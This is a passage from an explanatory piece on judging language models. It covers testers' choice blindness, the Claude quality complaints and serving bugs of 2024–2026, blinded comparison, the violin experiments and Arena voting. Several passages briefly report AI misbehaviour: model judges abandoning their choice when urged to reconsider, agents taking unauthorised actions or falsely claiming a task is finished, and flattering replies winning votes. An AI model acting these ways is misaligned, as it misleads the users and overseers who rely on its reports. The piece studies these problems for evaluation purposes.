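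A tester who wants to claim that a model saves time should list the tasks first, randomly assign each one to a model, and time them. If there are too few tasks to detect a plausible difference, the tester should report only that the model feels faster.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

Testers give reasons for their preferences, and developers often act on those reasons. For example, a tester might say they prefer a reply because it "shows more care for the user", and a team may then train the model to show more care. This assumes that the tester knows why they preferred it.

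Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed people the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but sometimes used sleight of hand to substitute the other face. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for preferring a face they had rejected.

Wu repeated the experiment with replies from AI models. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of replies and picked the better one in each. For half of the pairs, a second page then showed the reply they had picked and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, that page secretly showed the rejected reply instead, under a heading saying they had picked it as the better one. People raised no objection to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%).

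Wu gives a 95% interval of 86% to 94% for this figure, which treats the 200 trials as independent. But each person contributed four trials, and all the objections came from 11 of the 50 people. Allowing for this widens the interval to roughly 84–95%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

Language models then compared each justification with both replies to find out which one it described.

| What the justification described | Share of swaps |
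|---|---|
| The person objected that this was not their choice | 9% |
| The reply they had actually chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped reply they had rejected | 21% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |

People invented reasons in only about a fifth of the swaps, praising specific features of the reply they had rejected. One worker had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. Shown the other reply, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, the worker praised it for being specific and accurate. In a third of the swaps, people defended the reply they had actually chosen, so they remembered something of it even though they did not object when shown the other one. In many of the rest, people wrote too little to show what they remembered.

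Nine workers objected to none of their swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed that the website was faulty, or thought it wasn't worth complaining. So although nobody reported 91% of the swaps at the time, the share that nobody noticed is probably lower.

The participants were online workers judging short replies from a public dataset, and expert testers might do better. The workers' preferences were also weak. They agreed with the choices recorded in the dataset only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and it is easy to miss a swap between two replies that seem about equally good. A tester with strong views on a reply would probably notice if someone replaced it with its opposite. But comparisons between successive versions of a model often involve two competent and similar replies, and Wu's result is most relevant there.

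Wu also ran a similar test on 15 language models, telling each that it had preferred the reply it had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, since their earlier answer was still in the conversation. When Wu described their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice about 91% of the time. A model judge is therefore a poor replacement for a human one if the person asking reveals which answer they want.

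The easiest safeguard is to keep both replies on the screen while the tester writes the reason, and to have the tester copy out the sentence that decided their choice. Colleagues can then check whether the preferred reply contains what the tester praised and whether the rejected one lacks it. If a tester says they preferred a reply for its honesty but the sentence they copied is a compliment, the team should not train the model on the stated reason.

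## Do complaints that a model has got worse track real changes?

Some complaints track real changes and others don't, and usually only the developer can tell which. Most judgments about a model's character can't be checked against an official answer, but when users say a model has got worse, the developer can look up what it changed and when. The waves of complaints about Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, 2025 and 2026 are therefore a rough test of people's impressions.

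### Complaints when the model was the same

In 2024 many Reddit users agreed with a post claiming that Claude had recently become dumber, according to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*. The poster, who had cancelled their subscription, complained that Claude forgot tasks quickly and struggled with basic coding. Anthropic replied that it had made no changes. ChatGPT users had made similar complaints the year before.

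Askell said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that in the cases she had looked at, the model and its system prompt had not changed, and she thought people had probably been unlucky with a few prompts. She added that a prompt that worked two months ago may have worked only half the time even then. Fridman suggested that people also get used to a good model and expect more of it.

A model can seem to have got worse when it hasn't changed, because people reuse prompts that worked partly by luck. Suppose that a user saves ten prompts that each succeeded on the first try, and that the true success rate of each is 50%. When the user sends them again, about five will fail.

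Askell recommends sending the prompt four or ten times. This gives a rough idea of how often it works now, but not how often it used to work. If it now works half the time, a single past success is only 1.9 times as probable if the success rate used to be 95% as it is if the rate was always 50%, which is almost no evidence of a decline. Five past successes in a row would favour a decline by about 25 to 1. Someone whose prompt worked every day for a week and now fails half the time has good reason to complain.

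A popular model will also have many users who get poor results by chance. If a million people each give it ten tasks a week and its success rate stays at 80%, about 33,000 of them will see at least half of their tasks fail in any given week. A few hundred of them could fill a forum with sincere reports that the model has got worse.

Askell still thought Anthropic should always investigate such complaints, and she gave an example of a real change. Artifacts, a feature that displays documents and code beside the chat, adds text to the system prompt. When Anthropic switched it on by default, Claude's behaviour changed a little, and she advised people who preferred the old behaviour to try switching Artifacts off.

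Replies can also get worse while the model and the system prompt stay the same. This happened less than a year after the interview.

### Serving faults in August and September 2025

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Another corrupted the output of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and of Sonnet 4 until September 2. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* mentions odd characters and broken code in the replies. The third, in a compiler (software that translates programs into instructions for a chip), affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It disrupted the step that finds the most probable next words, so the software could pick a poor word even when the model's probabilities were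 right.

According to the incident log in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the routing error lasted from August 5 to September 4 and got worse from August 29. Anthropic put the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests at 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too, because the routing was "sticky".

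Sticky routing can make a fault much easier for some users to notice than for the developer. Suppose a model normally gives a bad reply 10% of the time, but 30% of the time when a request goes to the wrong server.

| Whose replies | Rate of bad replies during the fault | Replies needed before and during the fault to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| All users, 0.8% of requests misrouted | 10.16% | about 556,000 |
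| All users, 16% of requests misrouted | 13.2% | about 1,570 |
| One user whose requests all go to the wrong server | 30% | 59 |

The rates are invented, and the calculation assumes the usual 80% power and independent replies. But the example shows how a user could be right about a decline that barely changes the average. Other users, whose requests all went to the right servers, could honestly have reported that nothing was wrong.

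Complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded, according to Willison (2025) in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Willison therefore found it notable when a fault was first confirmed, one that degraded some Opus 4.1 replies for 56.5 hours.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The next wave of complaints concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It consists of a model and a harness, the software that manages the conversation, gives the model its instructions and lets it edit files and run programs. On April 23, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the harness.

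| Change | In force | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction limiting the length of replies | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default and explained the change in a message inside the tool. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and it eventually reversed the decision. The users had noticed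 a real drop in quality, which Anthropic had already measured and considered acceptable.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that on later turns the model can see why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour, engineers wanted to clear the old reasoning once. A bug instead cleared it on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. The model kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive.

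The length limit was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. With enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance, but the same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

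A 3% drop is too small for any single tester to notice. If the share of tasks solved fell from 80% to 77%, detecting the change would take about 2,940 tasks with each version of the prompt, and the length limit was in force for only four days. The 3% figure also covers only that limit. Anthropic did not publish an equivalent number for the lower effort setting or the bug, so 3% does not measure the whole decline.

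### Why Anthropic was slow to find the faults

Anthropic said in both years that the early reports were hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback. In 2025 it opened an investigation only when complaints became more frequent and persistent in late August, although the routing error had begun on August 5. In 2026 it started investigating in early March, but at first neither its staff's use of the tool nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

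Overlapping faults made the reports harder to interpret. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users described very different symptoms depending on when they used Claude Code and which features they relied on, so the reports would have seemed contradictory to anyone looking for a single cause.

Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its 2025 tests missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a model writes a broken line and then repairs it, it will pass a test that checks only the finished program, but a user watching it work will see the mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also stopped engineers from freely reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

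The 2026 bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and staff using the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning also hid it in most command-line sessions, even when Anthropic tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Willison (2026) reported having 11 idle sessions open after closing dozens more, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in recently started ones, though Anthropic considered them a corner case. Heavy users like him were well placed to notice the bug. An evaluation that starts every task in a new session would not detect it, however many tasks it included.

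Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact version the public gets, and to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

### The disputed evidence of April 2026

While Anthropic was still investigating, users tried to prove the decline themselves. VentureBeat (2026) describes the most detailed attempt, posted on April 2 by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD. Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and argued that the model had been reasoning less since February. Laurenzo said it stopped early more often, looked for the simplest fix, and edited code before researching it.

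Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, rejected Laurenzo's main conclusion. He replied that a February change Laurenzo had cited only hid the model's reasoning from the screen and did not reduce it. He thought two other changes had probably affected what users saw: Opus 4.6 had set its own level of reasoning since February 9, and the default effort had dropped to medium in early March. He answered "This is false" to a broader claim that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code, saying the company had announced the effort change in its changelog and in the tool.

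Laurenzo was right that Claude Code had got worse by early April and that less reasoning was part of the problem. The estimate of how much reasoning fell is weaker evidence, since hidden reasoning can look like missing reasoning in a log. Comparing logs from before and after a date also can't rule out that the work had become harder. Cherny's objection to the February date doesn't undermine the observation that the model edited before it researched, because that observation doesn't depend on seeing the model's reasoning.

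The benchmark evidence was poorer. On April 12 BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% and second place to 68.3% and tenth place. It called this proof that the model had been "nerfed", or deliberately weakened. Paul Calcraft, an independent software and AI researcher, pointed out that the earlier result came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that change came from a single result that BridgeMind had not repeated.

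If the later score is a plain average over its 30 tasks, the model averaged about 64% on the 24 new ones. It seems to have scored lower mainly because BridgeMind had added harder tasks. The 64% is only a rough figure, because Calcraft's 87.6% for the earlier run doesn't match BridgeMind's 83.3%, and they may have scored the tasks differently.

The timing also counts against the benchmark claim. By Anthropic's dates, none of the three changes was in force when BridgeMind made its announcement, two days after the reasoning bug was fixed and four days before the length limit was introduced. Some users may still have had lower effort then, because the April 7 changelog entry, as VentureBeat describes it, lists business customers and people paying through the API but not individual subscribers.

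Other numbers were no better. A popular post on X claimed that somebody had measured a 67% drop in Claude's intelligence. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in code quality. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Those tests compare two models, so they can't show that either got worse after release. Detecting a one-point difference would also take about 39,000 tasks per model.

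Anthropic's early statements also look worse in hindsight. On April 11, the day after Anthropic shipped the fix for the reasoning bug, Thariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, wrote that the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about quality. According to Nolan, Anthropic first implied that users were largely to blame, then defended some of the changes as being for their benefit, and finally admitted the faults. Weak benchmark evidence had made the complaints look easier to dismiss than they were.

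### Right about the change, wrong about the cause

Many users who correctly noticed a decline blamed it on causes that Anthropic denies. In 2025 they suspected that the company was throttling its models or had quietly swapped them. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) reports that many users thought the company had weakened Claude to control costs or to save computing power for its new Mythos model. Anthropic denied this both times and published specific technical causes. Outsiders can check that these causes match the dates and kinds of failure that users reported, though they can't verify the denials themselves.

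The theory about computing power was reasonable. Anthropic admitted to Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure, and on March 26 it had announced that subscribers would use up their session limits faster at busy times. Anthropic later concluded that the reasoning bug, which shipped the same day, probably drained those limits faster too. Users who reached their limits sooner that week could have been affected by the policy, the bug or both.

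A tester usually can't tell from the replies alone why a model seems worse, because different causes produce the same symptoms. A model that forgets its plan might be weaker, or it might be the same model without its earlier reasoning. If both would forget equally often, more replies won't show which it is.

Changing one condition at a time can help locate a fault. A user could have given Claude Code the same task in a new session and in one that had been idle for an hour. If the model forgot things only in the idle session, the fault had to be in how the tool handled idle sessions. Sending the task directly through the programming interface, which was unaffected throughout, would also have helped.

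OpenAI made a similar discovery in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. Its researchers read some of the attempts and thought the model didn't seem very bright, as earlier observers had thought of GPT-5.5. They then found that the harness, the software running the model, was discarding the model's private reasoning after every move. Changing two settings tripled the score. The model had been playing in a confused way, as the researchers thought, but the harness caused much of the confusion.

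Anthropic says users helped it find the 2026 faults by submitting feedback from inside the tool or posting specific, reproducible examples. Such reports are useful even when the user is wrong about the cause. They are more useful if they include the prompt, the date, the version of the tool, the effort setting and whether the session had been idle, since each of these details could have helped identify one of the 2026 faults.

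### Why these cases don't give a success rate

There is no reliable figure for how often users' complaints are right, because nobody keeps a list of the unfounded ones. Developers write long reports when they find a fault, but when they find nothing they usually publish a sentence or no reply at all. The share also depends on which waves of complaints are counted. If there have been four since 2023 and two were justified, it is 50%, but if smaller waves come every month, two justified ones in three years is about 6%. Willison's remark that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded is itself an impression. Faults that nobody complained about are also missing, so these cases can't show how many declines users overlook.

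A developer's own tests can also miss real problems, as Anthropic's did at first in both 2025 and 2026. Finding a fault settles the matter, but finding nothing may mean the company looked in the wrong place. Askell was probably right that most of the 2024 complaints were bad luck, although a fault like those of 2025 could have occurred even with the model and system prompt unchanged.

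## What does blinded side-by-side comparison correct, and what does it miss?

People who complain that a model has got worse are usually comparing its current replies with their memory of earlier ones. A developer who still has the old version can do better with a blinded side-by-side comparison, in which a tester sees both versions' replies to the same prompt, next to each other and without names. The tester doesn't have to remember the old model, and what they have read or hoped about the new one has much less influence on their verdict. Blinding doesn't change the tester's taste or improve their choice of prompts.

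### The procedure

A small team can run a comparison with nothing more than a spreadsheet and a colleague who does none of the judging.

1. The testers write their prompts. The team fixes the number of pairs and the question, such as "Which reply would you rather have received?", before anyone sees a reply.
2. The colleague sends each prompt to both models in new chats, with the same system prompt and settings.
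3. The colleague removes any mention of a model's name, randomly puts one reply on the left and the other on the right, and keeps the key to which is which in a separate file.
4. The tester reads both replies, chooses left, right or a tie, and writes down the reason.
5. The tester guesses which model wrote which reply, or notes that they can't tell.
6. The colleague opens the key only after the tester has handed in the notes on the last pair.

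*A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) follows similar steps with language models as judges, and also removes formatting and phrases typical of one model where possible. This helps testers compare advice, because headings and emoji distract from the content, but a comparison of manner should include them because users will see them.

The protocol drops any prompt to which a model gives no reply, which its designers acknowledge may skew the results. For testers the skew could be large. If the new version refuses ten of 100 prompts and wins 50 of the other 90, dropping the refusals gives it a 56% win rate, but counting them as losses gives it 50%, level with the old version. Testers should see refusals and error messages just as they see any other reply.

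### How many pairs

If testers have no preference between two models, every pair they decide is like a coin toss. The sign test calculates how often coin tosses would produce a result at least as lopsided as the real one. If one model wins $w$ of $n$ decided pairs, and $w$ is more than half of $n$, the probability is

$$P = 2\sum_{i=w}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

If a tester is equally likely to prefer either model, one of the two will win at least eight of ten decided pairs about 11% of the time. That figure includes a factor of 2 because either model could have come out ahead. To get below the usual 5% threshold, a model needs nine wins in ten decided pairs, or 15 in 20.

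To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference $p$, a tester needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

decided pairs.

| True preference for one model | Decided pairs needed | Total pairs if a quarter are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 27 |
| 70% | 47 | 63 |
| 65% | 85 | 114 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,044 |

Higher statistical power requires more comparisons. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* that an experiment with AI judges would need about 114 comparisons for a 90% chance of detecting a 65% preference.

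The sign test ignores ties, but the tester should still report them. If a new version wins 28 pairs, loses 12 and ties 60, its 70% win rate among decided pairs is statistically significant. But the tester had no preference in 60 of the 100 pairs, and a reader told only "70%" will imagine a much bigger difference between the versions.

The figures also assume that each pair comes from a different prompt. If a tester gets 47 pairs by sending five prompts nine or ten times each, and verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, those pairs give only as much information as about 13 independent ones.

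### What happened when violinists put on goggles

Many violinists believe the instruments Antonio Stradivari and Giuseppe Guarneri "del Gesù" made in the early 18th century sound better than new ones. Like experienced testers, these violinists have practised for decades and know the famous names. Some say they can recognise an old violin immediately.

In *Preferences among old and new violins* (2012), the acoustics researcher Claudia Fritz, the violin maker Joseph Curtin and colleagues asked 21 experienced players to try three new violins and three old ones, two by Stradivari and one by Guarneri. The old violins were worth about $10 million in total, roughly 100 times as much as the new ones. The players wore modified welders' goggles in a dimly lit hotel room, and a dab of scent under each chinrest masked the instruments' smell. The researcher who laid out the violins also wore goggles,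 to avoid accidentally revealing which were old.

Each player first compared ten pairs, playing each violin for one minute. The players didn't know that every pair consisted of an old violin and a new one, or that one pair came up twice. On average they chose the old violin in 3.7 of the nine different pairs. Only 11 of the 21 players chose the same violin both times from the repeated pair, about as many as would if they chose at random. Fritz and colleagues suggest that the violins may have been about equally good, or that a minute may be too short for a consistent judgment.

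The players then had 20 minutes with all six violins to choose one to take home. Thirteen chose a new one and eight an old one. By the sign test, this is no evidence that violinists prefer new instruments, because coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 38% of the time. But it is strong evidence against a large preference for old ones under these conditions. If 70% of such players preferred old violins, eight or fewer would choose one in only about one in 400 experiments of this size. When asked whether their chosen violin was old or new, three players guessed correctly, seven guessed wrongly and seven had no idea.

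Several well-known soloists objected. Frank Almond, who plays a 1715 Stradivari, argued on Inside the Arts that no professional would seriously judge a violin without playing it in a concert hall, because the best old instruments sound better from a distance. He added that a tiny adjustment or worn strings can make a violin sound quite different, and the owners had not let the researchers change anything on the old ones. Curtin and Fritz reply in *Response to criticisms of Preferences among old and new violins* that the owners considered their instruments well adjusted, and that players often reject a violin after a few minutes in a shop. They agree that a hall might give different results.

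Another objection is that the choice of instruments favoured the new ones. The researchers picked the three most impressive from a pool of about ten new violins, but had to take whatever old ones the owners would lend. Having the players wear goggles can't correct for how the violins were selected.

Hughes Borsarello, a French soloist exasperated by the hotel room, offered to help Fritz design a better experiment. Curtin's *Stradivari in Paris* describes how ten soloists tested six old and six new violins near Paris, after preliminary blind tests had narrowed down both groups. Each soloist had 75 minutes in a rehearsal room and 75 in a 300-seat concert hall, and could bring a listener, play with a pianist and compare the violins with their own. *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins*, which the team published in 2014, reports that six of the ten chose a new violin to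 replace their own for an imaginary concert tour.

The soloists also made 69 guesses about whether a violin was old or new. They were right 33 times and wrong 31 times, and five answers were too vague to count. On the last day, about fifty listeners compared how well three of the new violins and three Stradivaris carried in the hall. The new ones carried better, with or without an orchestra.

This largely answers the objection about the hall, but the objection about time is stronger. Niles (2014), in *Violinists can't tell a Strad from a new violin*, points out that the guessing took place in the last seven minutes of a long session, with 30 seconds for each violin. That was a fair test of players who claim to know at once. But Niles also says violinists have often told her that an old Italian violin takes years to learn, and a two-and-a-half-hour experiment can't rule this out.

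The soloists could still tell violins apart when blinded. Four of them preferred the same new violin, and four rejected outright a Stradivari that three others liked best. Their preferences were real and differed from one another, but did not follow the age of the violin.

The players' notes were also useful. John Soloninka, who took part in the 2012 study, had expected to hear the difference between Stradivarius and new violins. After reading the comments he had made while playing, he wrote that it was "hilarious how wrong my impressions were", in a remark published with National Geographic's *Violinists can’t tell the difference between Stradivarius violins and new ones* (2012). Without those comments, he might easily have remembered having doubts all along. Testers who write down their reasons before learning which model is which can't revise them in this way.

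### Public voting on Arena

The best-known blinded comparison of language models is Arena, a website that began as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and only then sees the names. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their ratings:

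$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of decided votes, and a lead of ten means winning 51.4%.

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model and advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which put it in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (Willison, *Initial impressions of Llama 4*). But Meta's announcement said the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one people could download. Arena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that no rule specifically forbade customised entries. When Arena added the released version, it ranked about 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick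 AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with the prompts, replies and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter noticed that the winning replies tended to open by praising the user, though this is one person's impression, not a count.

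The voters didn't know which model they were reading, so the high rating reflects how much they liked the replies, not Meta's reputation. The two versions may have differed in other ways too, so the case doesn't show how much each feature contributed. But it shows that a developer can tune a model to win blind votes, and that the resulting rating may be a poor guide to the model people will use.

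Arena has since changed its rules and calculations, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Since September 2025, if a model competed anonymously before release, Arena has marked its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. It also discards votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns and votes on replies that reveal the model's identity.

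In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into blind contests partway through. It found two new biases in these votes. People favoured the reply on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena now estimates both effects together with the ratings and removes them. In simplified form, the model becomes

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_{\text{left}} - \theta_{\text{right}} + \beta_1 d + \beta_2 s$$

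where $P$ is the chance that the left reply wins and each $\theta$ is a model's strength. The indicator $d$ is 1 if the contest began as an ordinary chat, and $s$ records which side, if either, shares a company with the earlier replies.

In other experiments, people have favoured the last reply on the screen, not the leftmost one. A team can't know in advance which position its own testers will favour, so it should randomise the sides instead of applying someone else's correction.

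By November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for everyday chat. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and the tenth model, Claude Opus 4.7, had 1,501. At that gap, Gemini 4 Carbon should beat Claude Opus 4.7 in only about 54% of decided votes. Detecting a preference that small would take roughly 1,400 decided pairs, so nobody could notice it by chatting. The released version of Llama 4 Maverick had fallen to 260th.

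The size of the gap also depends on the task. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of Arena's results, lists Gemini 4 Carbon 24 points above Claude Fable 5.2 for everyday chat, so Gemini should win about 53% of the time. For building web pages, Fable 5.2 was 55 points ahead and should win about 58%. The two entries for Fable 5.2 used different effort settings, which may explain part of the difference. In everyday chat, Fable 5.2 also tied with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, at 1,503 points. Most everyday questions are probably easy enough for both to answer well, which leaves voters to choose on style. Arena reports that its hardest prompts, about 5.5% of the total, separate models more sharply.

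### Recognising a model by its style

Blinding hides a model's name but not its writing style. A tester who has used a model for months may recognise its common phrases or the way it ends a reply, and then their expectations can influence their choice again. Suppose two versions are equally good, and a tester recognises the new one in 40% of pairs and chooses it in 80% of those. In the other 60%, the tester is equally likely to choose either. The new version will win 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 62% of the pairs, entirely because the tester expected it to be better.

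Testers' guesses about which model wrote each reply can help detect failed blinding. If most guesses are correct, the blinding may have failed, and the team can check whether the preference also appears in pairs where the tester couldn't tell. But if the new version is better, a tester who assumes that the better reply came from the newer model will also usually guess right. Recording the reason for each guess helps distinguish these cases. "It ended with its usual question" suggests recognition, while "it found the error" suggests a difference in quality.

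People can also prefer a familiar style without recognising it. Arena's voters favoured models from the company whose model they had just been using, even though they didn't see the models' names. They may have grown used to that model's style, or a related model may have continued the conversation more smoothly.

AI judges show a similar preference, and Ansari and colleagues measured how much of it depends on seeing the models' names. Eight models each answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question. With the names hidden and the answers in random order, judges placed their own answer 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges placed it. All eight models favoured their own answers, including some whose answers were among the weakest.

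For 200 of the questions, the same judges also ranked the same answers with the names shown. Showing the names reduced the preference by only 0.094 positions, or about 8%, so the judges seem to have favoured something in the answers themselves. These judges were language models ranking text that they had generated, so the figures don't carry over to people. People respond to names too, as when a false description of a model raised users' ratings of its intelligence. But the experiment is a good reason not to assume that hiding names makes a judge impartial.

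### What one exchange doesn't show

Most blind comparisons use one prompt and two replies, so they miss qualities of a model that appear only with long use. A compliment at the start of a reply may please a tester once and irritate them by the thirtieth time. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful in 2026 appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so comparing single replies would not have revealed it. According to National Geographic, one violinist made a similar complaint about the hotel room used for a blind violin test, comparing it to testing a Ferrari in a parking lot.

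A team can run a longer blind trial by giving each tester one unnamed version for a week and the other for the next, with half the testers starting on each. Each tester then provides only one comparison. With six testers, all six must prefer the same version for the sign test to reach the 5% level. With five, even a unanimous preference gives a probability of 6.25%. Daily scores add detail but don't increase the number of testers.

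A flattering or confident reply can also win when it is wrong. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 92% of respondents said they judge a model's output by its correctness, 59% by its clarity and 41% by how well it fits their work. A reader can judge clarity at once, but judging correctness means running the code or looking up the fact, which someone comparing dozens of pairs will be tempted to skip. A false claim to have finished a task will make a reply more attractive until somebody checks it.

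Arena seems to have recognised this limit. In October 2026 it introduced an Alignment Index, which uses records of real working sessions to measure how often AI agents take unauthorised actions or falsely claim to have finished. Testers can get some of the same benefit by marking each reply as correct, wrong or unchecked before choosing.

A win rate also measures only how one version compares with the other. If both flatter users in 40% of replies, testers may split evenly between them, and the problem won't show up in the win rate. The team has to count flattering replies separately.

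Finally, testers still choose their own prompts. Blinded testers who send only programming questions will learn which version programmers prefer. Arena's rankings for web pages and for everyday chat show that other users can have the opposite preference.

### A plan for six testers and two versions

Suppose a team wants to know whether people prefer the new version of its model to the old one, and whether the new one flatters more. The team has six testers, who each compare 48 pairs of replies, and a coordinator who won't judge any.

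| Part | Pairs per tester | Pairs in total | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal prompts | 30 | 180 | Which version people prefer |
| Shared prompts | 12 | 72 | Whether the testers agree with one another |
| Hidden repeats | 6 | 36 | Whether each tester agrees with themselves |

Each tester writes 30 different prompts before seeing any replies. Ten come from their own recent work, ten cover subjects they rarely ask about, and ten are based on messages from real users. The coordinator collects the 12 shared prompts from people outside the team.

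The coordinator sends each prompt once to each version, on the same day and through the app that customers use, and keeps any refusals. For the shared prompts, all six testers read the same two replies, so any disagreement comes from the testers, not from sampling. Each version appears on the left in half of each tester's personal pairs. For the hidden repeats, each tester sees six of their personal pairs again at least a day later, with the sides swapped.

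The six testers work alone, in half-hour sessions spread over four days, and don't discuss the replies or read each other's notes until everyone has finished. For every pair, they choose left, right or a tie, and copy out the sentence that decided their choice. They mark whether each reply contains praise the user hadn't earned, using a definition they agreed on beforehand. Then they guess which version is which and give a reason. At five minutes a pair, this takes each tester four hours.

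For the analysis, the coordinator relabels the versions X and Y and reveals which is new only after the team has written its conclusions. This prevents the team from looking harder for flaws in a result it doesn't like.

If a fifth of the 180 personal pairs are ties, 144 remain, and one version must win at least 85 of them for a statistically significant result. If the team wants to know only what these six people prefer, the plan has an 80% chance of detecting a true preference rate of about 62%. The false preference in the recognition example is also about 62%, so the team should look at the testers' guesses before it trusts a result near this level.

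To draw conclusions about testers in general, the team has to allow for differences in taste. If two verdicts from the same person have a correlation of just 0.05, the 144 verdicts give about as much information as 67 independent ones. Six people are also too few to estimate well how much testers differ. After allowing for both problems, the team can reliably detect only a preference of about 70% or stronger with this plan.

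To measure flattery, the team has 180 replies from each version, one for each personal prompt. If the old version flatters in 15% of replies and the replies are independent, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 27%.

The other two parts help explain the result. If six testers chose at random, they would all pick the same reply to a given shared prompt about one time in 32, so the chance of at least one unanimous verdict among the 12 prompts would be about a third. But if five of the 12 are unanimous, the testers clearly share some standards. If some testers consistently prefer X and others Y, the team should report the two groups separately. Matching choices on at least 25 of the 36 repeats would show that the testers, unlike the violinists, are more consistent than coin tosses.

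Small preferences are still impractical to detect with blinded comparison. Finding a 55% preference would take about 980 pairs, or nearly 14 hours of reading for each tester, even if every verdict were independent.

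## When can a tester's intuition about a model be trusted?

No team can run a four-day blinded trial for every hunch, so it needs some idea of which hunches to believe without one. Psychologists who studied intuition in firefighters, nurses, stockbrokers and many other professionals found that it becomes reliable when a job has stable cues and the person has had plenty of practice with prompt feedback. Testers of language models have both for some tasks, such as recognising a failure they have seen before, but little of either for others, such as predicting how a model will affect people who use it for months.

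### Two psychologists who expected to disagree

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), set out to map their disagreement about experts and found that they mostly agreed.

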